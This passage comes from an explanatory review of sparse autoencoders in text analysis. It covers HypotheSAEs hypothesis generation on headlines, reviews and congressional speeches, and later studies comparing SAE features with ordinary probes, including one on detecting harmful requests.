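3. GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a feature fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and names a concept that only the first ten contain. It does this three times. GPT-4o mini then checks each label against 200 texts, and the most accurate label becomes the hypothesis.
4. GPT-4o mini reads texts held out from all the earlier steps and marks which ones contain the concept. A second regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome.

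The first step trains an SAE only on the collection under study, which is the extreme case of a specialised SAE. The SAE can therefore be small, with about a thousand features, and still cover concepts that matter in that collection.

For the second step, let y be the outcomes, Z the strength of every feature on every text, and β a list with one coefficient per feature. For a numerical outcome, the regression minimises:

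`(1/N) ||y - Zβ||² + λ (|β_1| + |β_2| + ... + |β_M|)`

N is the number of texts and M is the number of features. The penalty on the right sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust λ until the desired number of nonzero coefficients remains, usually 20. They use a logistic version for yes-or-no outcomes.

### How rough a label can be

A predictive feature is useful here only if its label is predictive too. Movva and colleagues measure both with a separation score, which is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the feature or concept:

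`S = |average outcome when present - average outcome when absent|`

They prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, the label's score can't be far from the feature's if the two mostly occur in the same texts:

`|S_label - S_feature| ≤ (1 - min(recall, precision)) / min(q_label, q_feature)`

Precision is the share of concept-containing texts that activate the feature, and recall is the share of feature-activating texts that contain the concept. q_label is the share of all texts that do not contain the concept, and q_feature is the share that do not activate the feature.

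Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.16, and both it and its labelled concept occur in 5% of headlines. If recall and precision are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so the label must have a score of at least 0.055. If both are 0.7, the right-hand side is about 0.32, and the label might not predict clicks at all. The significant headline hypotheses had scores of 0.09 to 0.26, so the guarantee is useful only for very accurate labels. The theorem explains why the method can work, but evidence that it does work has to come from the held-out texts.

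### Headlines, reviews and speeches

Movva and colleagues tried the method on three collections:

- Pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown readers different headlines for the same article at random. The outcome was which headline got the higher click rate. They used 8,800 pairs for training and held out 4,400.
- Restaurant reviews from Yelp, with the star rating as the outcome. They trained on 200,000 reviews and held out 10,000.
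- Speeches in the US Congress from 2005 to 2007, with the speaker's party as the outcome. They trained on 114,000 speeches and held out 12,000.

The HypotheSAEs paper compared its method with three others. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model some texts with their outcomes and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per collection, and a hypothesis counted as significant if it still helped to predict the outcome alongside the other 19. The p-value threshold was 0.0025, to allow for testing 20 hypotheses at once.

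| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Headlines that mentioned being surprised, shocked or unprepared tended to get more clicks, while those that asked the reader a direct question got fewer. The significant headline hypotheses were weak predictors individually, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, though all 20 together reached 0.69.

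HypotheSAEs also added to what earlier researchers had found. Five hypotheses from a previous study of the headlines predicted clicks with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 new hypotheses raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. For the speeches, a list of 300 telltale phrases from earlier work had an AUROC of 0.61. The researchers generated 100 hypotheses for this comparison, and adding the 33 significant ones raised the AUROC to 0.74.

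There are fewer distinct ideas than significant hypotheses. Three of the 15 hypotheses for restaurant reviews concern rude or badly behaved staff, and a fourth describes poor customer service. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the best signs of a Republican speaker, but it is a procedural formula that may reflect which party was running the chamber more than what its members believed.

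*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that its method cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes on the speeches. NLParam cost $70 and HypoGeniC $11, and each took more than nine hours even though it used only 20,000 speeches. BERTopic cost the least, at 19 cents.

### What the held-out test leaves open

One labeller might describe a feature as "being surprised or shocked" and another as "unexpected events". Normally, they would argue about which label fits the feature better. The last step instead tests each label as a prediction about clicks, which can fail regardless of how the feature behaves. Both labels can also pass. The headline list includes one hypothesis about being surprised and another about surprising actions or outcomes, and both were significant.

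A label that passes the test on held-out texts may still describe its feature badly, but for this purpose only the label's meaning matters, and that depends on the annotator. GPT-4o mini helped choose the labels and then applied them to the held-out texts. If it applies "discomfort or embarrassment" more broadly than people would, the hypothesis could pass the test and still mislead an editor who acts on it.

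The test doesn't establish causes either. Upworthy chose at random which headline to show, but two headlines for the same article can differ in many ways. To learn whether surprise itself attracts readers, an editor would need to test headlines that differ only in how surprising they are. The held-out headlines also come from the same website, so the patterns may not apply elsewhere.

Missing features are harder to notice. If the SAE has no feature for irony, irony won't appear among the hypotheses, and a reader may conclude that it makes no difference. To find out what the method misses, Movva and colleagues used collections with known answers. In one, the outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five topics, and the method had to recover the topics. It matched two exactly and came close on the other three. For example, it proposed New York State highways for roads in the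 northeastern United States, and historical battles in general for battles since 1800. When these labels were applied to held-out articles, their average F1 score was 0.58, the best of the four methods but well below a perfect score of 1.

### Other ways to search for unknown patterns

Later studies have changed individual steps of the method. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that the regression's coefficients are biased and depend on how many features it includes, so it ranks features by their typical position across many regressions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for other facts about the texts when selecting features. A researcher studying the speeches could use this to compare only speakers with similar roles, which might remove procedural phrases from the list.

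*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead uses an SAE trained on an outside collection and tests its features without first selecting those that predict the outcome. Reusing an SAE avoids training a new one each time, but its features may miss concepts that are rare in the outside collection.

Few people would think to look for some of these patterns. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the answers of different language models and found corrupted characters more often in those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, than in those of a Qwen model, by 35 percentage points. The software that collected the answers might have caused the corruption, but a researcher would want to know about it either way.

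This kind of search may not need an SAE. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents ExperiGen, an AI agent that proposes and tests hypotheses. ExperiGen found more valid hypotheses than HypotheSAEs at every dataset size compared, and its compute use grew at a similar rate. The comparison comes from ExperiGen's developers, but it weakens the claim that SAEs have a special advantage in discovery.

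### Known concepts: 113 classification tasks

The evidence against SAEs for known concepts is more extensive. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and trained classifiers on the activation at the last token. For the SAE version, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose activations differed most between the two classes.

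Researchers tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had other methods. For each of 113 tasks, they chose the best of five standard methods on one set of examples and measured its AUROC on another. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. They chose SAE probes on 14 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average AUROC. Including them also didn't improve the average when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal. When some training labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

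Missing features don't explain all of this. One task was to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room". The dictionary had a feature for it, with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. On French translations, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire at all on the French phrase. The feature detected the English words, but its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't specify English.

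Wrong labels could also hide useful features. The best single feature for recognising places in Italy scored 0.989, but its automatic label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. Kantamneni and colleagues found it because they chose features by their activations. Searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

Their work also complicates the distinction between known and unknown concepts. When the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, a strong SAE feature fired on punctuation. This revealed a flaw in the data, since the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often in a space. Nobody had listed that pattern in advance, so it counts as a discovery. But the researchers also found punctuation when they ran an ordinary probe over other text and looked at where it was most active. They note that the SAE may still have an advantage, because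 it can separate patterns that a single probe would combine.

### Known concepts: harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a more practical problem, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's safeguards. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. They also tested on prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

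An ordinary probe scored an AUROC of over 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts. The researchers had expected a few SAE features to do better than the probe on these prompts, because the probe might learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The SAEs were first trained on general text formatted as user messages, so the team suspected that the SAEs lacked features for chats. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap between the SAE features and the ordinary probe, which is fairly good evidence that the training text caused part of the shortfall. The rest is harder to attribute to rare concepts, because adding the harmful prompts themselves to the training text made no clear difference. Resetting some of the features to make room for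 new ones also made no clear difference.

A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations lost only about 0.05 AUROC on the new prompts, or 0.04 after the chat training. The full dictionary could therefore express most of what separates harmful from harmless requests, but no small group of features did so reliably.

Smith and colleagues thought missing directions might be one cause among several. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly, or its features may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real one. They could not tell how much each contributed. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority but had found SAEs useful for checking data. Using one feature, they discovered that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they corrected this before comparing the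 methods. The correction probably helped the ordinary probe too.

### Features that exist but are hard to find

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question from the information it has. They used SAEs with 131,000 features on the chat version of Gemma 2, and used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, to choose the best features. In the later of the two layers they studied, the best single features were right about 80% of the time on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for an ordinary probe.

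They then tried the same features and probes on four other kinds of question, and results varied widely for both. On one collection similar to SQuAD, a few features matched the probe. On equations with an unknown variable, several features and the probe did well. Features chosen on SQuAD did badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on questions about the ages of celebrities, though the model might lack information about some of them.

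When Heindrich and colleagues searched the earlier layer separately for each task, they found good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but these were not the features they had chosen using SQuAD. Combining more of the features chosen on SQuAD didn't help on the other tasks. So the dictionary did contain relevant features, but it seems to have had different ones for different kinds of unanswerable question, and searching with examples of one kind didn't find the features for the others.

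A search through 131,000 features can also find a good match by luck. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with some main parts fixed at random values and found that these SAEs still did well when researchers picked the best features for a known concept. A feature that predicts a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept, especially if nobody has tested the feature on other data.

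*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also gives a reason to take missing features seriously. In its test on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but an SAE can rebuild much of its input without finding most of the features behind it.

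Changing the training method has not reliably solved the problem. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared an SAE trained on Pythia-160M with a new objective to an ordinary one on 113 tasks. With five features per task, the new SAE's average AUROC was lower by less than 0.01. The comparison covered only one pair of SAEs on a very small model. *Position* cites more encouraging work on known concepts, including a 2025 study by Arad and others that found SAEs can steer models well if researchers choose the right features.
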